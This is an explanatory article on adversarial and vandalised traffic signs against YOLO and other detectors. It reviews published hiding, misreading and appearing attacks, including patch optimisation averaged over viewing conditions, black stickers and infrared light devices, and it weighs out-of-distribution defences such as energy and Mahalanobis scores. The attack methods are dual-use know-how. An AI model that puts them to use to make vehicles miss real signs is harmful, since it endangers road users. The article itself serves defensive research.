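# Detecting altered and vandalised traffic signs with YOLO and other single-stage detectors: what the defences catch and what they miss

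## How a YOLO detector reads a traffic sign, and how signs are altered

Traffic sign recognition is the task of finding road signs in camera images and working out what each one means. Driver-assistance systems use it to display the speed limit, and automated vehicles use it to decide when to slow down or stop. Most current systems use neural networks trained on photographs of signs. Signs on the street fade, rust and pick up stickers and graffiti, so they often look different from those photographs. Since 2017, researchers have also designed stickers that make a network miss a stop sign or mistake it for something else. A system that detects the alteration could slow the vehicle, check a map or alert the driver.

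An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. YOLO is a family of such detectors often used in research on altered signs. It takes its name from *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), which introduced it as an alternative to systems that ran a classifier over many regions of an image in turn. The network predicts all the boxes and classes in one pass over the image, which makes it a single-stage detector. It processed 45 frames per second.

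### From the image to a list of boxes

Ultralytics, the company that maintains the best-known recent versions of YOLO, divides the network into three parts in *YOLO Architecture Explained*. A backbone turns the pixels into maps of visual features at several resolutions, a neck combines those maps, and a head turns the result into predictions.

The head makes predictions all over the image, whether or not anything is there. The 2015 network laid a 7 × 7 grid over the picture and predicted two boxes per cell, so 98 candidates in all. Redmon and Farhadi (2018), in *YOLOv3*, moved to three grids of different fineness, and *Daedalus* (2019), a paper on attacking detectors, counts 10,647 candidate boxes per image for that version. Each candidate in YOLOv3 consists of 85 numbers:

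- four for the position and size of the box;
- an objectness score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the box contains any object at all;
- 80 class scores, each an estimate of the probability that the object, if there is one, belongs to that class.

The 80 classes come from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The stop sign is the only road sign among those classes, which probably explains why so much of the research is about stop signs.

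To get a box's confidence for a class, the software multiplies the two kinds of score:

confidence = Pr(object) × Pr(class | object)

In the 2015 version, the objectness term also included how well the box was expected to fit. During training, a candidate box that matches no object adds to the error only through its objectness, so its class scores mean very little, and the detector relies mainly on objectness to separate signs from background.

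Nearly all the candidate boxes are empty or redundant, so the software then discards them. *Phantom Sponges* (2022), which describes an attack on this stage, gives the order of the steps. The software first deletes boxes whose objectness is below a threshold, then boxes whose highest confidence is below the threshold. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates by keeping only the box with the higher confidence where two overlap too much. It measures overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Ultralytics's current software defaults to a confidence threshold of 0.25, an overlap limit of 0.5 and a maximum of 300 boxes per image.

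A sticker can make a detector miss a sign by lowering only the objectness score. Suppose a clean stop sign gets an objectness of 0.90 and a stop-sign class score of 0.95. The confidence is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, far above the 0.25 threshold, so the detector reports a stop sign. If a sticker lowers the objectness to 0.20 and leaves the class score unchanged, the confidence falls to 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19. The software then deletes the box, and the class score is never passed on, even though it is still 0.95.

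An attacker can lower either factor, as *We Can Always Catch You* (2021), a paper on detecting patched objects, points out. Objectness may be the better target. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) calls it a serious vulnerability because, in YOLOv4, the image changes that disturb objectness partly overlap with those that disturb the class and those that disturb the box position.

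### Versions without objectness, and versions without NMS

YOLOv8, YOLO11 and YOLO26 have no separate objectness score. According to *TACO* (2024), a paper on camouflaging trucks against YOLOv8, the score had turned out to be redundant. For each location, the head in these versions outputs box values and one score per class, and the class score alone serves as the confidence. In YOLO26 that makes 84 numbers for 80 classes, against 85 in YOLOv3. The standalone YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 code keeps the older head, but Ultralytics' main package ships both models with the newer one, as YOLOv3u and YOLOv5u. Ultralytics' *YOLOv3 and YOLOv3u* describes the newer head as "objectness-free".

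The sticker in the example also works on the newer head, but there it has to lower the class score directly. The newer head also lacks a clue that separate objectness and class scores provide. *Active and Incremental Learning with Weak Supervision* (2020) observes that high objectness combined with low class scores may indicate an object of an unknown class. A heavily painted sign might well produce that pattern, with an objectness of 0.90 and a best class score of 0.20, for example. The product, 0.18, is almost the same as for the sign with the sticker, so the two signs look alike when there is only a single score per class, but the separate scores distinguish them.

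NMS is also now optional. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) credits YOLOv10 with introducing a second set of outputs that learns to give one box per object. YOLO26 has one head that produces 8,400 candidates for a 640-pixel image and needs NMS, and another that produces at most 300 finished detections without it. The paper calls the NMS-free head the default, but the current software uses NMS unless the user switches it off. The confidence threshold applies either way. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025), a review updated in September 2026, describes YOLO27, whose larger models need no NMS. However, Ultralytics still lists YOLO26, from January 2026, as its latest release.

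Distance makes all of this harder. The finest grid in these models has one location every 8 pixels, and a traffic sign can be smaller than that while the vehicle still has plenty of time to brake. Jocher and colleagues note that under the usual training rule, an object this small may match no location and so contribute nothing to training. YOLO26 changes the rule to include such objects.

### Cropped signs and two-stage detectors

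Much of the research on altered signs uses a classifier instead of a detector. The classifier receives an image already cropped to the sign and only has to choose the sign's class. An ordinary classifier always chooses a class, so its only possible error is choosing the wrong one. Tests on cropped signs therefore don't show whether a defence helps a detector find the sign in the full photograph, which is the step that failed for the stop sign in the example.

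Detectors are also harder to attack than classifiers in some respects. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues had already fooled a sign classifier before they attacked YOLOv2 in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017). For YOLOv2, they had to simulate a wider range of physical conditions, probably because a detector uses the sign's surroundings, and the stickers had to work wherever the sign appeared in the image. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) also found that the changes that had fooled classifiers were not enough to fool detectors. Attack or defence figures for cropped signs therefore cannot be assumed to hold for YOLO without a new test.

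A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. It can miss a sign because no proposal covers it or because the second stage rejects the proposal. It is usually slower than YOLO. Researchers often use it to check whether an attack designed for YOLO also works on a different type of detector.

### Kinds of alteration

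An altered sign is a real traffic sign whose appearance has changed through wear, vandalism or an attack. Wear covers fading, rust, dirt and bent plates. Vandalism covers graffiti and stickers added by people who were not trying to fool a machine. Both may cause a detector to fail, but in neither case has anyone searched for the marks that would do the most harm.

An adversarial patch is the product of such a search. It is a printed pattern, confined to one area, that someone has optimised to make a model err. The attacker pastes a trial pattern into pictures of signs, runs the detector, and adjusts the colours in whichever direction lowers (or raises) the relevant score, many times over. *AdROD* (2026), a paper on defending detectors in vehicles, writes the pasting step as

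X_adv = M ⊙ A(P) + (1 − M) ⊙ X

Here X is the original image, P the patch, and A the transformation that scales, turns and places it. M is a mask with the value 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The patch therefore replaces the image only where M is 1. The attacker varies A during the search so that the printed patch will work from many distances and angles. RP2, an early sticker attack on signs, does this by sampling the sign's size uniformly from a range, while the later SysAdv takes its sizes from recordings of real drives.

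Some patches look like coloured noise, but naturalistic patches look like ordinary pictures, logos or drawings, and a passer-by may take them for common vandalism. This resemblance makes it harder for any defence trained to find garish patterns to detect them.

A full printed overlay covers the whole face of the sign, so there is no edge between patch and sign for a defence to find. Eykholt and colleagues printed a complete, full-size stop sign with the altered colours built into the design. Projected light leaves no lasting mark. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, describes SLAP, an attack that shines a computed pattern onto a stop sign with a projector. The equation above describes this attack poorly because light adds to the colours underneath instead of replacing them. The survey also covers stickers on the camera, which can have similar effects but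 leave the sign unaltered.

### What the attacker wants

There are three types of attack on sign recognition. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a sign, a misreading attack makes it report the wrong sign class, and an appearing attack makes it report a sign where there is none. *NaturalAE* (2020) traces the terms "hiding" and "appearing" to Zhao and colleagues. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) divides misreading attacks by whether the attacker wants a particular wrong class or will accept any. Making a detector read a stop sign as some other sign is easier than making it read the sign as a particular speed limit.

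In the example, a misreading attack leaves objectness at 0.90 but changes the class scores, perhaps to 0.10 for the stop sign and 0.80 for a speed limit. The wrong class then has a confidence of 0.72, well above the threshold.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts an object as an appearing attack only if people do not perceive it as the target sign and it looks unremarkable in the street. If people as well as the detector take the object for a stop sign, the attacker has made a fake sign. In the paper's user study, 68% of participants identified one rival design containing the word STOP as a stop sign, so that design did not qualify.

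### Four outcomes, and where a flag can go

A flag is an output, separate from the sign class, that indicates a sign or region looks altered. A detector with this output can respond to an altered sign in four ways.

| Outcome | What the detector puts out | Likely effect on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Read correctly | A box with the right class, no flag | Normal behaviour |
| Misread | A box with a wrong class, no flag | Obeys the wrong sign |
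| Missed | No box for the sign, no flag | Drives as if there were no sign |
| Flagged | A warning, with or without the right class | Can slow down or seek other evidence |

An appearing attack falls outside the table, since the right output there is no sign at all.

After the threshold and NMS, YOLO's standard output has six numbers per object (four for the box, one for confidence and one for class), and none of them shows whether a sign has been altered. A designer can add classes for damaged signs, or compute an anomaly score (a measure of how unusual the sign looks) for each reported box. Neither method can flag the stop sign whose confidence fell to 0.19, because the software deletes boxes below the threshold before these checks begin. Hiding attacks are therefore hard for such defences to catch. A designer can also detect the sticker itself, with a patch class or a separate patch finder,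 but that detection must pass its own threshold.

Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would keep the sign in the example, but it would also keep more boxes around things that are not signs. Ultralytics warns of "some noise" for settings between 0.1 and 0.25. NMS can also remove a damage flag. By default it compares only boxes of the same class, so a "damaged sign" box at 0.60 and a "stop sign" box at 0.70 around the same plate both stay. If the user sets it to ignore class, it removes the damage box because that box has the lower score.

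### Measuring detectors, attacks and defences

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds. Average precision (AP) summarises precision over all levels of recall for one class, as a score from 0 to 100%, and mAP is the mean AP over all classes. A box counts as right if its class is correct and it overlaps the true box enough. Many papers require an overlap (IoU) of at least 0.5, while the COCO version averages AP over thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Redmon and Farhadi disliked the stricter COCO version, arguing that a wrong class is a far more obvious error than a slightly shifted box, and this objection is reasonable for traffic signs.

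Their other complaint, that AP depends only on how the boxes of a class rank against each other, is more serious here. Suppose an attack lowers the confidence of every stop sign in a test set to 0.19, and no false box scores above 0.10. If the test counts low-confidence boxes, as AP calculations normally do, the AP for stop signs is still 100%, but a vehicle with a confidence threshold of 0.25 would miss every sign.

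The attack success rate is the share of images or video frames in which the attack achieves its goal. It takes the fixed threshold into account but weights all frames equally. In Eykholt and colleagues' video, YOLO detected the stop sign only when the camera was close. Those last frames count as failures of the attack, even though the detection probably came too late to brake safely.

A defence's false alarm rate is the share of unaltered signs that it wrongly flags. Even a low rate can produce more false warnings than true ones, because most signs are unaltered. If one sign in 1,000 carries an adversarial patch and the defence wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones, a vehicle that passes 1,000 signs gets about ten false warnings and at most one true warning.

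Results also depend on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the scores. Black-box attackers lack that access, and Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, distinguish those who can read confidence scores, those who see only the final class, and those who build the attack on another model and hope that it transfers. Transfer is the natural route for someone who can only print something and attach it to a sign. Such an attacker touches only the sign, and Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, accordingly treat the camera input as a separate attack surface from the training data and the model.

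An attacker can know the detector without knowing the defence. A static attack ignores the defence under test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to defeat it too, for instance by searching for a patch that lowers the stop-sign score while keeping the anomaly score normal. A white-box attack can still be static, as when researchers optimise a patch with full access to YOLOv5 but don't include the patch finder in the search, then test the patch on YOLOv5 plus the patch finder. A high detection rate in such a test is weak evidence that the patch finder would stop an attacker who has a copy of it.

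## What altered signs do to a detector with no defence

For most of 2017, researchers could fool classifiers of cropped signs with printed patterns but had not managed to make an object detector reliably miss a stop sign. They began to succeed in December, by optimising the patterns against detectors themselves and for many viewpoints at once.

### The dispute of 2017 and 2018

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) photographed stop signs from a car and used three standard methods to compute changes to each picture that would make YOLO miss the sign. They printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. With the method that did the most harm at close range, YOLO detected 29% of the altered signs at 0.5 metres, against 65% of the clean ones. At 1.5 metres the alteration made almost no difference,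 with YOLO detecting 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the clean ones. The team concluded that distance destroys the pattern, because its fine detail disappears when the sign takes up fewer pixels. They argued that a car approaching such a sign would still detect it in most frames.

Two details in the same results were evidence against this. At 1.5 metres YOLO also missed nearly three quarters of the clean prints, so the attack could cause few additional misses. The team had also computed some patterns against a classifier instead of YOLO, and these were coarser. One set of them did more harm from further away. YOLO found 7% of those signs at 1.5 metres, compared with 30% of the matching clean ones. That set had only 30 signs, but the result suggested that a coarse pattern could still work at a distance.

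Meanwhile, the RP2 attack had produced posters and stickers that made classifiers misread a stop sign. In a second paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the RP2 images and videos through YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published photographs. In the videos they found the altered signs about as well as the real ones, though the paper gives no rates.

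Lu and colleagues' explanation was that the RP2 tests had made the attacker's job too easy. Those tests cropped each image to the sign and shrank it to 32 × 32 pixels, so the sign filled the picture whatever the distance. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign, and it does so inexactly, so the pattern appears in a slightly different position each time. YOLO also uses pixels outside the box. To fool a detector, a pattern would have to work despite all of this and despite changes in angle and light. Lu and colleagues saw "no evidence that such patterns exist", but said they were not claiming that detectors were immune.

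In December 2017, Eykholt and colleagues released their first video of stickers that made YOLO miss a stop sign. They published the method and measurements in 2018 in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. They optimised the patterns against YOLOv2, then printed and filmed them in two forms, a poster covering the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers. They also ran the videos through Faster R-CNN, although they had not designed the patterns for it. The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector reported no stop sign.

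| Alteration | YOLOv2, indoors | YOLOv2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

These figures show that such patterns exist, but they are a poor guide to how often one would work on a road. Each percentage comes from only 209 to 249 frames of video, and the paper gives no miss rate for a clean sign filmed in the same way. Faster R-CNN ran with a confidence threshold of 80%, so a sign detected with 70% confidence counted as missed. The filming also began only 30 feet (about 9 metres) from the sign. A car at 50 km/h needs roughly 14 metres of hard braking to stop, so it could not stop before the sign even if it braked where the filming began.

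The same team also tried an appearing attack, using stickers on a wall and a cupboard to make YOLOv2 detect stop signs that weren't there. It worked in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The team called these results preliminary because they had spent much less time on this attack.

### Why averaging over viewing conditions made the difference

In their attacks on YOLO, Lu and colleagues had optimised each pattern for a single picture. The RP2 team had already averaged over photographs taken from different distances and angles, but against classifiers of cropped signs, so their patterns did not have to work at every size and position in a full scene. A pattern optimised for a single picture can fail at other distances. Suppose a clean stop sign has a confidence of 0.90 at 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres. One pattern lowers this to 0.05 at 5 metres and has no effect at the other distances,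 while another lowers it to 0.20 at all four. A search that uses only the picture taken at 5 metres selects the first pattern. A search that uses the average over the four distances selects the second, because it leaves an average confidence of 0.20 rather than 0.69. With a threshold of 0.25, the second pattern hides the sign at all four distances instead of only at 5 metres.

In the notation used earlier for pasting a patch into an image, the attacker looks for the patch P that minimises

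mean over A of S(X_adv)

where S is the highest stop-sign confidence in any candidate box and A stands for the distance, angle, position and lighting, which vary from one trial to the next. Averaging favours coarse patterns, since fine detail contributes nothing in the trials where the sign is small. It also answers the objection about inexact boxes, because the pattern has to work wherever it falls relative to the detector's grid. For YOLOv2, Eykholt and colleagues placed and rotated the sign at random throughout the search.

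Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) reached a similar result for Faster R-CNN in *ShapeShifter*, with a better control. They adapted the averaging method, known as Expectation over Transformation, from classifiers to detectors. They set up a real stop sign beside each altered one in a parking lot and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet (60 metres) away, at 5 to 15 miles per hour. Faster R-CNN recognised the real sign in every frame. One altered sign was designed to make the detector report a person. Faster R-CNN recognised it as a stop sign in only 1 of 405 frames, reported a person in 190 and detected nothing in the other 214. It never recognised the other two altered signs, over 445 and 367 frames respectively.

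The attack worked over roughly the range of conditions that the team had simulated and averaged over in its search. The simulations did not include steep viewing angles, and in the indoor photographs taken at 60 degrees, Faster R-CNN recognised all three signs again, with confidences of 0.70 to 0.93.

Patterns that fooled the detector more reliably were also easier for people to notice. The detector failed to identify a conspicuous version of the "person" sign correctly in 14 of 15 indoor photographs, but failed on a fainter version in only 2. Chen and colleagues accepted that people would probably notice the stronger patterns but would still recognise the sign as a stop sign.

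Averaging over views did not make the patterns work on other models either. When the team gave the same photographs to two versions of SSD, a single-stage detector like YOLO, both recognised one of the three signs in all 15 photographs. One version recognised the "person" sign in 2 photographs and the other in 11. Later attackers have specifically aimed to make their attacks transfer between models. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* tests its appearing attack, DiffSign, on YOLO versions from v3 to v11 and on several other detectors.

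### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved towards alterations that people are less likely to notice or recognise as an attack, though much of it still uses classifiers.

Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, used plain black and white rectangles as stickers and looked for one position that would work on every sign, so that an attacker would not need a separate design for each. They attacked LISA-CNN, a small classifier of US signs, by digitally adding the stickers to three Street View images, one each of a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign. With one black sticker in the best position, the classifier labelled all three signs as pedestrian crossings, with confidences of 65% to 88%. A single white sticker changed the labels for the stop and merge signs but not the yield sign.

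Three edited images are very little evidence, and the most effective black sticker hid a good part of the sign's face, measuring 40% by 50% of the sign's dimensions. The result is still relevant to vandalism because the stickers have no pattern and the search set only their size and position. Someone who wasn't trying to fool a detector could put a black sticker in the same place by chance.

A patch in the middle of a sign covers the number or symbol that drivers look at. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore confined their pattern to a narrow ring along the sign's edge and matched its colours and texture to the surroundings. They tested it on four classifiers of cropped Chinese signs. In edited images, the best success rate against each classifier was between 80% and 92%. The team then printed signs designed against one of the four, photographed them from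 0.5 to 1.5 metres and cropped the photographs before classification. The attack succeeded 78.3% of the time against the classifier it was designed for and 43% to 52% against the other three. The attack weakened with distance, which the team attributed partly to the small A4 prints.

Neither Ji and colleagues nor Etim and Szefer tested a detector, so these results don't show how well the attacks would work against YOLO. The classifiers were given cropped images and didn't have to locate the sign. An attack on the rim could be stronger against a detector, which needs the outline to place its box, or weaker, because a ring this thin shrinks to less than a pixel at a distance.

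In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) ran YOLOv5n, the smallest YOLOv5 model, on a small test vehicle. They trained it on German signs pasted into backgrounds from the vehicle's camera. They designed three naturalistic patches against a larger YOLOv5 model trained on the same data. For comparison, they also tested plain white and black squares of the same sizes, a control that most attack papers leave out. The vehicle and the sign stood still, and the team recorded the average stop-sign confidence over 15 seconds for three positions of each patch. The table shows part of the results as changes from the clean sign's confidence.

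| Patch size and distance | Clean sign | White square | Black square | Naturalistic patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 0.30 m | 0.78 | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.13 to −0.22 |
| Large, 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.36 |
| Large, 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.04 to −0.11 |
| Large, 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | about −0.01 |

Optimising the patch clearly helped when it was small and close, where plain squares had no effect. With large patches, most of the loss came from covering the sign, and at 0.60 metres the black square did more harm than any of the three designs. By 0.90 metres, the naturalistic patches had almost no effect.

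The lowest average confidence in the experiment was about 0.40, so none of these averages would make the detector miss the sign at the usual threshold of 0.25, although confidence may have fallen lower in single frames or positions. These patches were much weaker than the posters of 2018, probably in part because they had to look like natural pictures, which limited the patterns the attackers could use. They also covered only part of the sign, and the attackers had designed them on a different model from the one in the vehicle.

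Infrared light produced the largest recent effects. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) placed a spinning bar of infrared lights in front of a sign. The device is almost transparent to a person, but a camera without an infrared filter records a glowing disc or a pair of wedges over the sign. The team developed the attack on two classifiers and tested the same recordings on ten other models, including two detectors. The attack success rates against those detectors for the stop sign were as follows.

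| Detector and light pattern | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11, disc | 0% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLO11, wedges | 0% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN, disc | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN, wedges | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The paper reports misclassified frames without separating YOLO11's missed signs from its wrong classes. YOLO11 made almost no errors when the device was spinning with its lights off, so the light caused the errors. Against ResNet-50, one of the two classifiers used to develop the attack, the success rate was at least 99.7% at every distance. Against YOLO11, the attack failed completely at 5 metres, although the classifier results alone would have led readers to expect it to work there.

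The attack worked better at greater distances, the opposite of the result in the printed-patch experiments. This is probably because the glow has no fine detail to lose and a more distant sign has fewer legible pixels around the glow. A detector that fails at 15 to 20 metres and is correct at 5 metres is dangerous in a moving car because the correct reading comes late.

The attack works only if the camera lacks an infrared filter and the light is dim enough for a long exposure, so it does not work in bright daylight. In the team's test, adding a filter to the same camera removed the effect entirely.

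### Ordinary changes to a sign

In *Effects of Real-Life Traffic Sign Alteration on YOLOv7*, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2023) trained YOLOv7 on four classes (stop signs, speed limits, pedestrian crossings and traffic lights), then varied the shape, colour, wording, visibility and location of signs without optimising the changes to fool the detector. The paper reports most results as graphs of confidence for single examples, and its ordinary test set had only nine stop signs, so it is better evidence for which changes matter than for how often they cause errors.

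Shape mattered most. The model classified a green octagon with the word STOP as a stop sign with more than 80% confidence. It did the same for red octagons with the letters KFC, so the wording had little influence. Colour also had some effect, since confidence in stop signs and speed limits dropped furthest as the amount of red approached zero.

Snow-like patches gradually lowered the model's confidence as they covered more of a stop sign. But when they hid the upper edge of the octagon, the model failed to detect the sign even if most of it was still visible. The same amount of snow at the bottom did not have this effect. The model recognised the stop sign with high confidence from more than 45 degrees to one side and began to fail only past about 70 degrees.

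Changing a sign's location caused a different problem. Riya and colleagues printed signs on clothing and placed others behind a vehicle or in the middle of the road. They report very high confidence for the signs on clothing, which they regard as a serious weakness. This has the same effect as an appearing attack, although it involves no optimisation. A KFC octagon belongs in the same group. These detections are consistent with the detector's training, because no label in the data distinguished a sign that applies to the road from a picture of one.

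Some of these findings probably depend on the training set. It had only four classes, so the stop sign was the only octagon and no other red sign had a similar shape. Many signs share a shape and differ only in a number or symbol, so a model trained to separate dozens of them should rely more on that content. Graffiti over the digits of a speed limit may therefore matter more than the KFC result suggests.

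### How vandalism and optimised attacks differ in effect

Vandalism mostly harms a detector by hiding parts of the sign. Confidence tends to fall as more of the sign is covered, but a sign that people can read easily will usually still be detected. Chen and colleagues give four examples from COCO of stop signs that were in another language, marked with graffiti or stickers, or partly hidden by the weather. Their Faster R-CNN model recognised all four, three with 99% confidence and one with 64%. These results are only an illustration, because the examples were picked by hand and the model had trained on COCO, so it may have seen these pictures before. The same model recognised the signs that Chen and colleagues had altered themselves in only 1 of more than 1,200 frames.

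An optimised pattern can cause far more failures than the amount it hides would suggest. In those drive-by tests, the white lettering and octagonal outline were intact, so the sign still had all the features that mattered most in the YOLOv7 study. But the pattern's effect depends on the model and viewing conditions the attacker designed it for, whereas covering the top of a sign removes information that any detector is likely to need.

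The contrast is less sharp for plain stickers and for position. At some distances, a large black square harmed YOLOv5n as much as a naturalistic patch did, and Etim and Szefer fooled their classifier without any pattern. When Kühr and colleagues moved their infrared disc from its most effective position to one that partly covered the letter S, the attack's success rate against ResNet-50 at 10 metres fell from 100% to 5%. With enough stickers on enough signs, some vandals will hit the most effective position by chance.

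Large tests also suggest that optimised patches fail more often than the well-known demonstrations imply. *REAP* (2022), a benchmark of more than 14,000 signs in real driving scenes, rendered patches onto each sign with matching perspective and lighting. Clearly visible patches fooled an undefended model on fewer than 28% of the signs. This figure is a better measure of the average risk than of the risk from a determined attacker, who needs only one sign and can choose a favourable one. An error in single frames also does not necessarily make a vehicle disobey the sign, so tests on production cars need separate treatment.

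A detector usually still draws a box around a vandalised sign, so a system meant to flag altered signs has a box to examine, which it would not have if an attack had successfully hidden the sign.

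## Scoring a sign as abnormal without training on altered signs

A detector usually still draws a box around a vandalised sign, so a system can check the contents of the box for anything unusual, even if it has never seen an altered sign. The system learns what intact signs look like and flags any that differ too much, so its designers don't have to predict what vandals or attackers will do. Researchers call an input unlike the training data "out-of-distribution". The main published test of this approach on a recent YOLO model gave poor results, though it used everyday objects rather than altered signs.

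### Why low confidence is a poor warning

A detector learns a fixed list of classes, none of which is "abnormal sign". Many classifiers end in softmax, a function that turns raw class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If such a classifier is trained on 43 types of sign and is shown one painted black, it still divides all the probability among those 43. YOLO can give every class a low score, but then the software deletes the box.

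The simplest warning, flagging every sign with a confidence between, say, 0.25 and 0.50, would also flag many intact signs because they are far away or blurred. In Lu and colleagues' photographs, YOLO missed many more clean signs at 1.5 metres than at 0.5. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) cites earlier findings that confidence also depends on the size and position of the box.

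It would also miss many successful misreading attacks. The wrong readings in the earlier speed-limit example and in Etim and Szefer's black-sticker test all had confidences well above 0.50.

### Energy scores

The raw class scores, known as logits, contain information that softmax removes. For logits f₁ to f_K, softmax gives class k the probability

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

while the energy score is

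E = −T · log Σ_j exp(f_j / T)

where T is a constant, often set to 1. Familiar inputs should have low energy and unfamiliar ones high energy. Suppose a network with three classes gives a clean stop sign the logits 10, 2 and 1, and a defaced one 5, −3 and −4. Every logit has dropped by 5, which makes no difference to softmax, so both signs get a probability of 99.95%. The energy, however, rises from −10.0 to −5.0, and a threshold of −8 would flag the defaced sign. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), which proposed the score, gives a real case. The network assigned probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 to a familiar and an unfamiliar image, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

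The energy score can miss attacks that make the network misread a sign. If an attack changes the clean sign's logits to 2, 10 and 1, the network assigns 99.95% probability to a different sign, but the energy is still −10.0. The formula sums over all classes, so the energy does not depend on which class has the high logit. A strong misreading attack can therefore leave the energy normal even if the attacker did not design it to evade the score.

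According to *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* (2026), detection methods that derive energy from the known classes tend to confuse unknown objects with background, and parts of known objects with unknown objects. A stop sign half hidden by a branch could therefore be mistaken for an unknown object.

### Distance in feature space

Another approach compares the features inside the box with those of familiar objects. Lee and colleagues' version works as follows:

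1. Take the features that the last stage of the backbone produced inside the box, average them, and scale the result to length 1. Call this z.
2. From detections in the training images, compute the mean feature μ_c of each class, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features normally vary around those means.
3. Compute the distance to the nearest class, d = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).
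4. Correct d for any remaining effect of box size, then rank it among familiar objects whose boxes have a similar size and also touch, or don't touch, the image border. Flag the object if it is among the most distant 5%.

The formula in step 3 is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar objects vary little.

On BDD100K, a collection of street scenes, a single threshold meant to give 5% false alarms produced between 0% and 36.6%, depending on the size of the box and whether it touched the image border. Step 4 narrowed the range to 2.6% to 5.8% by ranking each box against others that were similar in both respects. The box around a sign grows as the vehicle approaches and often ends up at the edge of the image, so a single threshold could flag an intact sign at one distance and not at another. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples,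 the single threshold wrongly rejected a traffic sign at the image border.

Performance also depended heavily on which layer the features came from. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unknown object is scored as less familiar than a randomly chosen known one (50% is chance). For a detector trained on PASCAL-VOC, which has 20 everyday classes, AUROC was 93.0% with features from the end of the backbone and 65.0% with features from just before the class scores. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that training does not require the later layers to keep information that is irrelevant to separating the known classes. If that is right, a detector that has learned to read signs despite dirt and stickers may have discarded the information needed to flag an altered sign.

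These results are for Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, not YOLO, and the unknown objects belonged to entirely different classes. In one example, the detector labelled a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96, and the distance score flagged the error. A sticker on a stop sign is a much smaller change. A misreading attack may also move the features towards the mean of another known sign, so that step 3 would measure them as close to a familiar class.

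### Training with synthetic outliers

Designers can also train the network to give unfamiliar things a high energy. They still need no altered signs, because they can use generated or unrelated examples as outliers. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of such methods on plant images, describes the two terms that this adds to the training error:

L = mean of max(0, E_in − m_in)² + mean of max(0, m_out − E_out)²

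The first mean is taken over familiar examples and the second over outliers. With m_in = −9 and m_out = −6, a clean sign with an energy of −10 adds nothing to the loss, while an outlier at −8 adds (−6 + 8)² = 4. Training reduces this loss by raising the outlier's energy.

Retraining with synthetic outliers helped in Lee and colleagues' comparison, which set each threshold to give 5% false alarms on known objects. With a Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL-VOC and unknown objects from COCO, the plain energy score missed 57% of the wrong detections. VOS, which retrains the detector with synthetic outliers, missed 46%. Their own distance score missed 44% without retraining. They also cite an analysis in which most of VOS's advantage disappeared when the known and unknown objects came from the same collection of photographs. This suggests that VOS may help less with altered signs, which stand in the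 same streets as intact signs and are seen by the same camera.

Methods differ in what they teach the detector to do with an outlier. *Dream-Box* (2025) generates outlier objects and trains the first stage of Faster R-CNN to detect them as objects, so that they get a box and an energy score. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) instead fine-tunes the detector to treat outliers that resemble the known classes as background. For a YOLO model trained on BDD100K, this removed 91% of false detections on unknown objects. The method could help against objects that only look like signs, but it is risky for real signs that have been altered. If the detector learns to treat those as background too, it will miss them and have nothing to flag.

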